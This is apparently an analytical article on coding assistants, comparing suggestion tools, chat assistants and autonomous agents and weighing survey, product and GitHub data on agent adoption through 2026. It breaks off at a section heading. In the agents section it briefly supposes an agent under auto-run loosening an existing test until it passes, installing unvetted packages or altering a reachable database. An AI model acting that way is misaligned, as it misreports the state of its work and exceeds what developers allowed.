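# Do constrained coding assistants survive competition with autonomous agents? The market evidence

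## Kinds of coding assistant and what limits them

Coding assistants are programs that help people write software using a large language model, an AI system that generates text and code from text. GitHub Copilot, the first to reach a mass market, suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. Many newer products, which programmers call agents, take a written request, edit the relevant files, run commands, fix errors along the way and return finished work. Both kinds are on sale in late 2026, often within one product.

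Whether the more limited tools can compete also matters outside the software industry. Vendors have a reason to build in control if buyers pay extra for it, and to remove it if competition rewards tools that act alone. Whether buyers want control and whether competition rewards autonomy are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. A buyer can want more control and still choose the tool that does more by itself because it gets more done.

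One small job shows how the tools differ. A developer wants a website's signup form to collect an email address and reject malformed ones. That takes four edits: the new field, a function that checks the address, a line that calls the function when a visitor submits the form, and an automated test. Then someone has to run the tests. In the counts below, a human decision is a point where the work waits for the developer to choose. The counts assume that everything works the first time, which favors all the tools.

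### Suggestions

A suggestion is code that the tool proposes at the cursor and that enters the file only if the developer accepts it. In *Tab, Tab, Bug*, Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined two editors with public source code, Zed and Visual Studio Code with GitHub Copilot, and found the same sequence in both. Any of eight kinds of action, including typing, deleting, undoing and moving the cursor, can trigger a request to the model. The editor then gathers context: code the developer viewed recently, recent edits (including ones since undone), the code around the cursor, definitions from other files, an outline of the file and any current error messages. It also marks the region that the model may rewrite. The model returns a new version of that region, and the editor displays the difference, usually as grey text. The developer presses Tab to accept the change or Escape to dismiss it.

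All this has to happen while the developer is still thinking about the same line, so the model has to be fast. *Mellum* (Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues, 2025) describes a completion model that JetBrains, a maker of code editors, built to answer 90% of requests within 500 milliseconds. The model has 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. JetBrains trained it partly by having it fill in the missing middle of files, and in later training capped that middle at 700 characters to prevent overlong completions. The team found that chat models cost too much and respond too slowly for this work, and often ignore the code below the cursor. At GitHub, large models were too slow for a feature that runs many times a minute and small general ones gave poor suggestions, so the company trained its own. Suggestions are therefore short partly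 for engineering reasons, which would still apply even if developers wanted longer ones.

Roughly one in ten usable cloud completions in JetBrains editors ends up in a file. The editors show only a third of the completions that still fit the code when they arrive, and developers accept about 30% of those they see, according to *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026). Developers can tolerate such a low rate because dismissing an unwanted completion takes only a glance.

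A newer form, the next-edit suggestion, also proposes changes away from the cursor. In an example from Microsoft (2025), a developer renames a class from Point to Point3D, and the tool suggests adding a third coordinate and updating the distance formula to match. IBM's *Get code predictions*, a tutorial for its Bob editor, describes a developer adding a function that validates an email address. The editor then offers to jump to line 37, where a form should call the function. Pressing Tab once moves the cursor there, and pressing it again accepts the edit.

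With ordinary suggestions, the developer makes nine decisions for the signup form: where to make each of the four edits, whether to accept each one, and whether to run the tests. With next-edit suggestions, the developer makes about as many decisions but confirms each location instead of choosing it, which takes less thought.

A suggestion tool cannot change a project until a developer accepts a suggestion, but it can send code to a model before then. Lyu and colleagues describe a developer who briefly opened a configuration file containing a secret key, which the tool later suggested in plain text somewhere else. Putting the file on the editor's exclusion list did not help, because recently viewed code reached the model by another route. Developers may also accept suggestions without inspecting them closely. The same researchers surveyed 385 people, 241 of them professional developers. Only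 12.3% of the participating developers reported explicitly verifying the security of suggested code, and 32.0% said they skimmed it or rarely scrutinised it.

### Chat assistants

A chat assistant answers questions and writes code in a conversation but leaves the developer to apply the code. The developer types a request and can attach files, selected code, error messages or failing tests. The model replies with an explanation and blocks of code. Microsoft's *Examine GitHub Copilot Chat view features* describes buttons beside each block for applying it to the file, inserting it at the cursor or copying it. It also describes a button that places a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) in the terminal. In Copilot's "ask" mode, code enters a file only when the developer presses Apply or pastes it by hand.

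The signup form now takes six decisions: one request, four blocks to apply and one test run. As with suggestions, the developer can look at the code before anything in the project changes. The mistakes can be larger, though, because one misunderstanding can affect the whole answer. If the model's rule for valid addresses wrongly rejects those with a plus sign, the test it wrote in the same reply will probably omit such an address too, and will pass.

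The word "chat" no longer reliably identifies this kind of tool. Microsoft's *Use chat in VS Code* describes how the chat panel in Visual Studio Code runs agents, and its sample request, "Add input validation to the signup form", leads the agent to edit files. A figure for "chat use" in 2026 may therefore include a lot of agent use.

### Agents

An agent works on a task over many steps, reading and editing files, running commands and acting on the results. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent. The program around the model, called the harness, sends it the request, instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as running a command. If it requests a tool call, the harness carries it out, appends the output to the conversation and sends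 the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, which is one reason agents need more computing than code suggestions do.

In the signup form example, an agent would search for the form and any existing validation code, draft a plan, edit the files, then write the test and run it. If the test failed, the agent would use the error message to try a correction in the next round. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the same cycle into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and notes that the user can interrupt at any point.

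On long tasks, the conversation can outgrow what a model can take in at once, so the harness replaces it with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation can get lost in the process. A developer who began by writing "leave the billing code alone" cannot be sure that the model still sees that instruction two hours later. Anthropic advises users to keep lasting rules in a separate file.

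The number of decisions depends on the agent's settings. Many agents can show an approval prompt, a request for permission before a given action. With a prompt for every edit and command, the signup form takes seven decisions: the request, four edits, one test run and a final review. Each failed test adds two more, one for the correction and one for the new run. Under auto-run, which turns off approval prompts, only the request and the review remain. An agent on its tightest setting involves its user about as often as a chat assistant does, so counting decisions doesn't distinguish the two.

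According to Microsoft's *Get started with GitHub Copilot agent mode*, the agent in Visual Studio can change only files within the open project's directory, but terminal commands run with the same permissions as the Visual Studio process. Under auto-run, before the developer reads any of its changes, an agent working on a form could install an unvetted software package, loosen an existing test until it passes, or alter a database that the developer's account can reach.

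### Cloud agents

A cloud agent works on its own remote machine and returns a result for review. *The third era of AI software development*, by Cursor co-founder Truell, describes the cloud agents that the code editor company sells. Each runs on a separate virtual machine, works for hours, tests its own output and returns logs, video recordings and live previews. Agents on a developer's own computer compete for its resources and need frequent attention, so Truell says developers can practically run only a few at once, a limit that cloud agents remove. Cloud agents commonly deliver their work as a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that someone reviews before merging it into the project.

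The developer is left with two decisions, assigning the task and merging the result. A form field hardly needs hours on a remote machine, but a redesign of the whole signup process would involve the same two decisions. Working remotely protects the developer's own computer, though the agent can still affect anything for which the remote machine holds credentials. The agent can also misread the task at the start. If the company meant to check addresses by sending a confirmation email, the agent may spend all afternoon building and polishing the wrong thing. Truell presents recordings and previews as quicker to review than lists of changed lines, and they probably are, but a video of the form refusing one bad address is weak evidence about the code behind it.

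### Constrained, autonomous and controllable

Constraint, autonomy and controllability are separate properties. A constrained assistant is a product designed so that it can only make suggestions or give answers, whatever its settings. Autonomy is how much a tool does between one human decision and the next, and a user can often change it with a keystroke. Controllability is how easily a user can foresee, limit, check, stop and undo what a tool does.

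A constrained tool can still be hard to control. The tool in the leaked-key case could only make suggestions, yet its user could not limit what it sent to the model. A cloud agent has fewer constraints and can work unattended for hours, but the developer keeps control over the result when it arrives as a single pull request that can be rejected in full.

Coding assistants can be compared on five dimensions. Permission to act determines whether a tool is constrained. The size of the change and the time between human decisions indicate how autonomous it is. Ease of review and ease of undoing changes cover the parts of controllability that an outsider can most readily observe.

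| | Suggestion | Chat assistant | Agent | Cloud agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | Usually a few lines | Several blocks of code | Many files | Many files, up to a whole feature |
| Permission to act | None without a keypress | None without a click or paste | Edits files and runs commands, with or without approval prompts | Edits files and runs commands on a remote machine |
| Time between human decisions | Seconds | Up to some minutes | Seconds with approval prompts, hours without | Often hours |
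| Ease of review | Easy piece by piece | Moderate, all in one reply | Harder: many edits, plus commands and their effects | Harder: much work at once, often through summaries and recordings |
| Ease of undoing | One keystroke | One keystroke per block | Good for tracked file edits, poor for outside effects | Refuse the pull request; outside effects remain |
| Decisions on the signup form | 9 | 6 | 7 with approval prompts, 2 with auto-run | 2 |

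Vendors offer undo as a safeguard, but it works best on direct file edits, the part of an agent's work that most resembles a suggestion. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it so the user can go back, but Anthropic notes that this does not cover databases, deployments or other remote systems. In Visual Studio Code, stopping an agent does not undo the actions it has completed, restoring a checkpoint does not reverse changes to external services, and the list of edits awaiting review omits those made through terminal commands.

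### Published autonomy levels

Engineers have divided automation into levels for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's in-house agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for undersea remote control, and cites the levels of driving automation as a later example. For AI agents, it uses the five levels that Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025).

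Feng and colleagues name each level after the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant, whose views the agent seeks while it leads. At level 4 the user is an approver, needed only when the agent is stuck or about to do something consequential. At level 5 the user is an observer with an emergency off switch. Based on public releases and demonstrations as of June 2025, they put Microsoft Copilot at level 1, GitHub's Copilot agent at level 3 and Devin, an agent from the company Cognition, at level 4. An earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces, uses some of the same labels for the AI's role instead, so "consultant" is level 2 and "collaborator"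 is level 3.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, as do the definitions above. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. Their scheme fits coding tools less well in other ways. Suggestions and chat are both level 1, so a shift from one to the other doesn't change the level. Level 5 also makes loss of control part of the definition of high autonomy, since the user can intervene only by switching the agent off. An agent that works all night but accepts corrections at any time would not qualify for level 5.

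Their proposed test starts an agent on a task with no help, adds user involvement step by step until the agent reaches a set success rate, and assigns an autonomy level based on the help it needed. A better model would then raise the level of an otherwise unchanged product, which fits poorly with the idea that the designer chooses the level of autonomy.

The difference between constrained assistants and agents is closer to what Feng and colleagues call agency, the capacity to carry out intended actions, which depends on the tools an agent has. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) divides agency into five levels as well, from reasoning over supplied text to final writes that are hard to reverse. It also distinguishes approval, which depends on how the interaction is designed, from reversibility, which depends on the action itself. For example, an approval prompt lets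 a person refuse the deletion of a database but doesn't make the deletion reversible.

Surveys use different categories again. In 2025, DORA's *Survey Questions*, from Google's research programme on software delivery, offered respondents four modes of use: predictive text; chat; "collaborative" use for broad, coordinated code changes; and an agent mode in which AI operates autonomously in the background, possibly without direct oversight. A developer who sits with an agent and approves each edit might well have ticked "collaborative", so counts based on that wording could miss many people who use agents in the sense meant here.

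### Hard cases

A next-edit tool remains constrained even when it jumps between files. It looks like a step towards an agent, but it has almost no autonomy because nothing changes without a keypress. Cursor's *Tab completion* explains that a change in one file can bring up a small window offering a related edit in another. *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions* (Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds, 2026) describes how Microsoft built longer jumps within a single file for Copilot. One model predicts where the next edit belongs and another writes it. The developer sees an excerpt from one affected line, decides whether to jump, and then reviews the edit in place. In a trial comparing it with the older version, developers wrote 23% more code through next-edit suggestions but rejected distant suggestions more often than nearby ones. The team retrained the location model with penalties for needless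 jumps, and rejections fell. Distant suggestions are also harder to review, because the developer may not have been thinking about that code.

An agent that asks before every command has little autonomy, but it is not a constrained assistant. Claude Code has a Manual mode that asks for permission before most file edits, shell commands and network access. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user can leave that mode with Shift+Tab. The approval prompt for a command can also include an option to approve it and switch to auto mode, where a second model reviews actions in place of the user. Recent versions start in auto mode unless someone has chosen otherwise. GitHub (2026) offers a similar choice for each Copilot session in Visual Studio Code, from a default level through one that bypasses approvals to "Autopilot", in which agents approve their own actions. Manual mode does not fit clearly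 into the levels of Feng and colleagues, because approval before each action belongs to level 1 but an agent that draws up its own plan belongs higher.

Planning modes are less restrictive than their name suggests. In Claude Code's plan mode, the model reads files, runs shell commands to explore the project and proposes changes without editing the source. Approving the plan moves the session straight into editing, and the "Start Implementation" button in Copilot's planning agent does the same. These modes are phases in an agent's work. A planner sold with no ability to run commands or change files would be constrained, because it could only return an answer. It would also be fairly autonomous, because it might read and reason for an hour between human decisions. Safin and Balta describe a similar system, a monitor that runs continuously and can only read the systems it watches.

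The "apply" button on a chat tool shifts a little of the work from the developer to the software without changing the kind of tool. The developer decides to insert a block of code, and Copilot works out where in the file it should go, which creates a small opportunity for error. Copilot's edit mode goes further by writing changes into several files before the developer decides whether to keep or undo them, so it does not fit the definition of a chat assistant. It is not an agent either, because it does not run commands and act on the results.

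### Launches from 2021 to 2026

The dates below are those of first public access, including previews, except where the entry states otherwise.

- **June 2021:** GitHub Copilot, a suggestion tool, in technical preview. General release followed in June 2022.
- **2023:** Cursor, a code editor built around AI, and Copilot Chat, which moved from beta to general release in December.
- **March 2024:** Devin, which Cognition announced as an AI software engineer.
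- **February 2025:** Copilot's next-edit suggestions and, as a research preview, Anthropic's Claude Code.
- **April 2025:** Codex CLI, OpenAI's agent for the developer's own machine. The name had earlier belonged to the model behind the first Copilot.
- **May 2025:** the cloud version of Codex and GitHub's own cloud agent for Copilot.
- **Early 2026:** the Cursor cloud agents that Truell describes, successors to the background agents that the company had introduced in 2025.
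- **Spring 2026:** Autopilot for Copilot in Visual Studio Code, in public preview.

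## How many developers use suggestions, chat and agents

Roughly three in ten developers used agents at work in mid-2025, and a year later between six and nine in ten did, depending on the survey. There is much less evidence on suggestions, because surveys have mostly counted only the developers who use nothing more autonomous, so a developer who uses both suggestions and agents appears only as an agent user.

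### Surveys from 2025

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, runs the best-known annual survey of programmers. In its *Developer Survey 2025*, 31,877 people answered a question about using AI agents at work, whether for development or other tasks. The question defined agents as autonomous software that can operate "with minimal to no direct human intervention". Thirty-one percent used agents (14% daily, 9% weekly and 8% less often). Another 17% planned to start, 14% used AI "exclusively in copilot/autocomplete mode", and 38% neither used agents nor planned to.

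None of those options covered chat. A developer who asked ChatGPT for code every day but never ran an agent could only say whether they planned to use agents. Many evidently said they did not, since 28% of the professionals whom Stack Overflow classed as AI users had no plans for agents. The 14% therefore leaves out a large share of the people who relied on constrained assistants.

Another question in the same survey gives a better estimate. About 78% of respondents used AI tools in their development work, and subtracting the 31% who used agents leaves about 48% who used AI without agents. This is rough, because slightly different groups answered the two questions and the subtraction assumes that every agent user also reported using AI tools. If it is about right, developers who used only suggestions and chat outnumbered agent users by about three to two in mid-2025.

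DORA's 2025 survey, whose four modes of use appear above, found a similar pattern. According to TechRepublic's *Google DORA Research*, 61% of respondents never used agent mode, while 25% had AI conversations about coding tasks a few times a day. DORA worded the agent mode option narrowly, so the 39% who had used it at least once probably exclude some people who ran agents and watched them. When asked where they used AI, 55% of respondents named chatbots and 41% named AI built into their development environment.

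Developers who tried agents in 2025 often did not keep using them. Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, tracked activity in its customers' tools instead of surveying people. Its *AI as Amplifier* reports that fewer than 10% of those who used agents in the first week tracked were still using them to write code ten weeks later. A survey that counts anyone who uses agents "monthly or infrequently" would have included many of the people who soon stopped.

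### The April 2026 poll and its mislabelled chart

By the following spring, agent use had almost doubled, and most of the growth was in daily use. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* reports a poll of 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April 2026. It found that 59% used agents at work (37% daily, 13% weekly and 9% less often), though most rarely or never let them run entirely unattended. Another 4% planned to start, 16% used only non-autonomous AI, and 21% used no AI. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, far too small to explain a 28-point rise.

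The chart that compares the two years puts the 2025 figures beside the wrong answers. In 2025, 14% of people used AI exclusively for autocomplete and 37% had no plans to use agents, but the chart labels the 14% as using no AI and the 37% as using only non-autonomous AI. It therefore appears to show the use of only non-autonomous AI falling from 37% to 16%, and the use of no AI rising from 14% to 21%.

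Even after the two figures are swapped back, they can't be compared directly because the answer options changed. "Exclusively in copilot/autocomplete mode" leaves out chat, while "other AI-assisted technology that is not autonomous" includes it. The subtraction above allows a fairer comparison. The share of people who used AI but not agents fell from about 48% in 2025 to between 16% and 20% in April 2026. The share who used no AI went from about 21% to between 21% and 25%. Both ranges depend on how many of those planning to start using agents already used other AI.

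The group that relied on constrained tools alone shrank, probably by more than the chart shows. The apparent jump in people avoiding AI comes mostly from the labels.

### The full 2026 survey

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries, but only about 14,400 people answered the questions on attitudes to AI and trust in it. The survey overlaps only partly with the April poll, and is the better source where it does.

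Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) reports that 83% of all respondents used at least one AI tool at work. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) puts the earlier figures at 44% in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, so AI use was still rising, but slowly. This is further evidence against a retreat. Most of the recent change has been among people who already used AI.

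The last two figures in that series are not fully comparable. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), Stack Overflow asked about AI in the respondent's "development process" until 2025, and about AI tools or agents "in your role at work" in 2026. It also stopped asking whether respondents were developers by profession, so Our World in Data substituted people who create code as a primary part of their job.

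Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 66% of AI users use coding agents and 63% use chatbots, so chat has clearly not disappeared. The two figures add up to 129%, so at least 29% of AI users must use both. The 66% is harder to interpret because the same post also calls the category "AI coding assistants/agents", and someone who uses Copilot only for completions could reasonably have ticked it. The largest survey of 2026 therefore doesn't separate suggestions from agents.

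The joint category still gives a rough ceiling for daily agent use. Of the people in it, 73% used such tools daily. If the 66% refers to AI users, as the post words it, these daily users make up about 40% of all respondents (0.83 × 0.66 × 0.73). If it refers to everyone who answered, they make up 48%. The April poll's figure for daily agent use, 37%, is below both.

### Why 59% and 90% can both be reported

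JetBrains surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 and got far higher numbers. In its *AI Coding Agents* (2026), 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. Stack Overflow's weekly figure is 50%. News stories tend to compare JetBrains' 90% with Stack Overflow's 59% instead, which understates the gap because the 59% includes people who use agents once a month or less.

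| | Stack Overflow, 2025 | Stack Overflow, April 2026 | JetBrains, May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 31,877 | About 1,100 | More than 15,000 |
| Who they were | Visitors to the site and others, including learners | Developers, managers, executives, students and others | Professional developers |
| Use agents daily | 14% | 37% | 68% |
| Use agents at least weekly | 23% | 50% | 90% |
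| Use agents at any frequency | 31% | 59% | At least 90% |

The mix of jobs explains little of this gap. Stack Overflow's poll included executives, students and academic researchers, but agent use among its full-stack developers was also 59%. Timing explains somewhat more, because agent use in Stack Overflow's surveys rose by about 2.5 percentage points a month over the preceding year. A survey one to three months later might find it a few points higher, or perhaps ten if growth was speeding up.

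The two companies also reached different people. Stack Overflow promotes its annual survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, and Our World in Data warns that the respondents are not a random sample. JetBrains translated its survey into eight languages, set quotas for each region, and reweighted the answers by region, employment status, programming language and familiarity with its own products. That should make its sample more representative of developers worldwide. But if people who are keen on AI are more likely to finish a long survey about developer tools, the weighted result will still be too high in every region.

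Part of the difference between the surveys is in how many developers use any AI. In Stack Overflow's April poll, 21% used none. JetBrains found in January that 90% of developers regularly used at least one AI tool at work, so 10% did not.

The rest of the difference probably reflects what people call an agent. Stack Overflow's 2025 definition specifies minimal to no human intervention, so a developer who approves every edit might well answer no. JetBrains counted use "in one form or another", on the developer's own machine or in the cloud. Since the chat panel in a code editor may now run an agent, many people could answer yes to JetBrains without having changed much about how they work. Even people who say they use agents use the word loosely. Of 8,323 respondents who told Stack Overflow in 2025 that they used or developed agents, 82% included ChatGPT among the ready-made "agents, copilots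 or assistants" they had used.

JetBrains' own earlier figures give another reason for caution. JetBrains (2026) found that 74% of developers had adopted a specialised AI tool for development by January 2026, counting assistants, editors and agents. For 90% to be using agents every week by the summer, at least 16% of developers would have had to go from no specialised tool to weekly agent use in about half a year. That could have happened, since some agents spread fast in those months, but a looser understanding of the word "agent" would produce the same figure.

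Product data give a more reliable minimum for agent use. In the summer survey, 39% of developers used Claude Code at work, 16% used Codex and 7% used OpenCode, all of which are agents whatever their settings. Depending on how much those groups overlap, between 39% and 62% of professional developers used at least one of the three. Others used agents inside Copilot, Cursor and similar products, but these data don't show how many. It seems safe to conclude that at least half of professional developers were using agents regularly by mid-2026. The 90% figure is plausible only under a broad definition of agent use.

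### What a product's share can show

In the same JetBrains survey, the share of developers using Claude Code rose from 18% in January to 39%, and Codex rose from 3% to 16%. Copilot fell from 29% a year earlier to 21%, and Cursor fell from 18% in January to 12%.

Copilot became famous for suggestions, but it has also offered chat since 2023 and agents since 2025, and its share counts users of all three. A fall in that share therefore doesn't show that fewer developers use suggestions. Suppose 20 of the original 29 users in every hundred developers wanted only suggestions and the other nine used the agent. A fall to 21 could mean that eight agent users left for Claude Code and all the suggestion users stayed, or that eight suggestion users left and all the agent users stayed.

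The shortcut can mislead because competition between agents can shrink a product's share without any change in what developers want from suggestions. Cursor's own figures, below, show that its users had already moved heavily towards agents, yet it lost a third of its share in about half a year. Copilot lost a little over a quarter in a full year. Part of Cursor's loss was in China, where it fell from 28% of developers to 16%.

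Product shares also depend heavily on which group is counted. Copilot's 21% in the JetBrains survey is a share of all professional developers. Stack Overflow's full 2026 survey puts Copilot at 59% and Claude Code at 66%, under the heading of developers' "agents of choice". Those shares add up to 125%, so many developers must use both, and many of them may run agents in Claude Code and keep Copilot for completions. The published shares are not enough to confirm this, but they give no reason to assume that developers who adopted Claude Code stopped using suggestions.

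### Cursor's ratio of Tab users to agent users

Cursor is one of the few companies that have published figures for both suggestions and agents within one product. According to Truell, it had about 2.5 users of Tab, its suggestion feature, for every agent user in March 2025. By early 2026, it had two agent users for every Tab user.

The number of agent users per Tab user thus rose fivefold, from 0.4 to 2. This could have happened without anyone giving up suggestions. Suppose Cursor began with 250 Tab users and 100 agent users. All three later outcomes below fit the published ratio.

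| | Tab users | Agent users |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 250 | 100 |
| Early 2026, if Tab use held steady | 250 | 500 |
| Early 2026, if Tab use shrank | 100 | 200 |
| Early 2026, if Tab use grew | 750 | 1,500 |

The last row is plausible, because Truell also states that agent usage in Cursor grew more than 15 times in a year. If the number of agent users grew that much, a fivefold change in the ratio implies that the number of Tab users tripled. But the figure may instead measure requests or tokens. It would then be no evidence about the number of Tab users, because the same people may have given agents more work.

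Truell also writes that "most Cursor users never touch the tab key". This adds little new information, because it nearly follows from the ratio of two agent users for each Tab user. If every user counted uses at least one of the two features, Tab users make up a third of the total when nobody uses both, and half when every Tab user also runs agents. Most users therefore do not use Tab, unless every Tab user also runs agents. By the same reasoning, at least 71% of users used Tab in March 2025.

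So the share of Cursor's users who use Tab fell from a clear majority to at most half. This could still be the steady case, in which the original 250 people keep using Tab and the newcomers never start. Only data that follows individual users over time could show whether this happened, and Cursor has not published any. Even the steady case would be a problem for a company that sells only suggestions, because its existing customers might stay but people new to AI coding tools would start somewhere else.

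The change at Cursor is in the same direction as in the surveys, but its size may be peculiar to Cursor. Truell published the figures the day after the company launched its new cloud agents, in a post arguing that such agents were the future, and he did not define a "user" of either feature. Cursor's customers also chose an editor built around AI, and by mid-2026 they were only about one in eight professional developers. Developers who want completions inside the editor they already have are more likely to be using something else.

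### Agent traces in public GitHub projects

Researchers can also look for signs of agents in code, rather than rely on what developers say about their habits. GitHub hosts millions of public projects, and many agents leave traces in them. Some agents read instructions from a file with a recognisable name, and some sign the commits (saved sets of changes) they make.

*Agentic Much?* (2026) searched 128,018 projects for signs of coding agents and found agent files in 12,861. Another 2,606 had no visible agent files, but their version control settings excluded such files, which suggests that someone was using an agent and keeping its files private. A further 12,951 had neither sign but contained commits marked as involving an agent. In total, 28,418 projects, or 22.2%, showed at least one of these signs.

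The study's higher estimate, 28.7%, allows for agents that leave no marker in their commits. Among projects with agent files, only 61% also had marked commits, so a search of commits alone would have missed about four in ten. If such a search misses the same proportion of agent-using projects without agent files, the 12,951 found in that group imply about 21,200, bringing the total to nearly 36,700. This assumes the same detection rate in both groups, which is a guess. People who write an instruction file probably use agents more, and heavier use leaves more marked commits to find.

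Adoption was rising while the researchers measured it. A companion paper, *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), put the share at 15% to 19% as of mid-October 2025. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) examined a later sample of new projects and found adoption more than twice as high as in the original study, with strong signs that some use went undetected. The difference does not reflect growth over time alone, because agents are easier to adopt in new projects, whose owners have no established way of working to change.

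More recently, Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), an automatically updated index, sampled 1,990 of the most recent public pull requests up to the end of November 2026 and found traces of an agent in 17.8% of them. Claude Code alone accounted for 16.9%. For October, the same index gives 30.1% across 32 programming languages. Such a large gap between figures a month apart from one source suggests how much the result depends on the counting method.

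Much agent work is invisible to all these methods:

- Codex leaves no public mark when a developer runs it from the command line, and its commits appear under the developer's own name.
- Most work done with an agent inside an editor also appears as the developer's own.
- Some projects combine a pull request's commits into one when they merge it, which can strip out the agent's signature.
- Nobody outside a company can search its private projects, where Copilot and Devin do much of their business.

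The marks that identify an agent's work also change. Cursor signed almost nothing before February 2026, then began signing about a million commits a month, so the surge in its visible output reflects labelling more than use. The opposite seems to have happened to Jules, Google's cloud agent. Amplifying's count for Jules dropped from 13,700 pull requests a week in December 2025 to nine in late November 2026, though the accompanying text still calls it a "quiet riser". The count for Copilot's cloud agent fell from about 43,000 a week in early May to 170. Amplifying treats Copilot's fall as real, but a broken signal is a more likely explanation for a drop of more than 99%. Amplifying's weekly trends are therefore too unreliable to support conclusions about either product.

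Accepted suggestions leave no public trace. A completion that a developer accepts with Tab enters the file like typed text, and the developer commits it under their own name. GitHub data can therefore show growth in agent use but not a decline in suggestions. A project full of agent commits may also contain thousands of accepted completions. Project counts also don't measure how many developers use agents, because one developer can leave agent traces in ten projects, and a single agent commit is enough for a project with fifty contributors to be counted.

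### People, code and spending

The figures above measure the share of people or projects that use each kind of tool. Each kind's share of the code written or the money spent can be quite different. If nine developers in a team of ten accept a few completions a day and the tenth runs several agents at once, suggestions have 90% of the users, but the agents may write most of the code and account for most of the bill.

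Most estimates of how much code AI generates come from developers' own impressions. *The Hype Meets the Data* (Askayo, 2026) reports that the 7,258 web developers in the State of AI survey put the AI-generated share of their code at 56% on average, up from 28% in 2025. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) attributes its figure to the JetBrains survey, in which 90% of developers used agents weekly. This is a secondhand report from a minor outlet, but if the figure is right, people still write about half the code even when nearly all developers use agents.

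Neither figure separates agents from suggestions, since accepted completions are also AI-generated code. A company can separate them using its own records. At Cursor, cloud agents created 35% of the pull requests merged internally in early 2026, according to Truell. Because Cursor's developers build agents for a living, this is probably near the upper end of agent use at the time. A count of pull requests also treats a one-line fix the same as a new feature.

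Token consumption is more concentrated than use of the tools. Cursor (2026) reports that the most active 10% of its users consumed nearly two-thirds of all tokens over four weeks in 2026, so the average person in that group used about 17 times as many tokens as the average person outside it. Much of the difference comes from how they work. In the most engaged group, 86.6% started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the middle and the top tenth. On one day in June, 81% of heavy users ran subagents, which take on part of another agent's task, compared with 15% of users in the middle band.

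Token counts only approximate spending, because models differ so much in price. On Cursor's own benchmark in November 2026, the average task cost $0.31 with the cheapest model listed and $10.51 with the most expensive. Two developers who both count as weekly agent users in a survey could do the same number of tasks, yet one could spend more than thirty times as much as the other.

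## What happened to products built on suggestions or chat

Several products built on suggestions or chat closed in 2025 and 2026, as agents were spreading. These closures don't by themselves show that constrained assistants lost to agents, because some had other causes, some of the closed products already contained agents, and companies were also shutting down agent products in the same months.

### Four kinds of survival

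A coding assistant can survive in four ways: its maker can stay in business as an independent company, the product can stay on sale under its own name, its main feature can continue inside a larger product, and someone can keep improving that feature rather than only maintaining it.

Any of these can happen without the others. Supermaven, a completion tool, lost both its independence and its place on the market, but its technology went into Cursor. The company Amp dropped completions and carried on profitably. Amazon still serves existing customers of Q Developer, its assistant for code editors, but now fixes only critical bugs. A shutdown notice usually concerns only the product, so it is weak evidence about whether developers can still get the same kind of help elsewhere.

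### Closures that agents do not explain

Kite, a San Francisco start-up founded in 2014, offered code completions that ran on the developer's own machine. Silicon Republic's *AI-assisted coding start-up Kite sunsets after failing to take flight* (2022) reports that it shut down in November 2022, sixteen months before Cognition announced Devin. According to DevClass' *Kite AI coding pulled down to earth*, founder Adam Smith said that the technology was not ready and that Kite had failed to make money from its 500,000 active developers because "individual developers do not pay for tools". DevClass points out that most of Kite's functions were free, and that companies such as Microsoft give developer tools away to promote their platforms. Kite's main new competitor, Copilot, was also a suggestion tool at the time.

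Microsoft later discontinued IntelliCode, its free Visual Studio Code extension for AI completions. heise online's *VS Code deactivates IntelliCode in favor of the paid Copilot* cites a well-hidden notice of the decision from mid-November 2025. The extension had more than 60 million downloads. DevClass' *VS Code update brings agent overload, TypeScript 7 preview* reports that figure as users, but many of the downloads were probably idle. Microsoft directed people to Copilot, which includes 2,000 free completions a month and requires a subscription after that. DevClass suspects that Microsoft's motive was to sell subscriptions.

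In *Let's build the world's best open-source autocomplete, together*, Kilo, which makes a coding agent, instead described the end of IntelliCode as an example of the industry sidelining completions in favour of prompting. That explanation does not fit, because Microsoft replaced one suggestion tool with another that it could charge for.

Supermaven's closure also moved customers between suggestion tools. The company sold fast completions as a plugin for other companies' editors. Cursor bought it in November 2024. In *Supermaven joins Cursor*, Truell promised that the plugin would "remain maintained", though Cursor would be the main focus. The plugin closed a year later. Supermaven refunded its customers and advised those on Visual Studio Code to switch to Cursor, whose completion feature had absorbed parts of Supermaven (Supermaven, 2025). It also kept completions running free for existing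 customers, after users of JetBrains editors and the text editor Neovim said how much they liked the tool.

When Supermaven closed, it kept its completions running and cut off only one function entirely, "agent conversations", a recent addition that customers rarely used. The closure therefore hardly shows that agents won. It is also weak evidence about demand for agents, because people had bought Supermaven for its completions.

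### Vendors that blamed the move to agents

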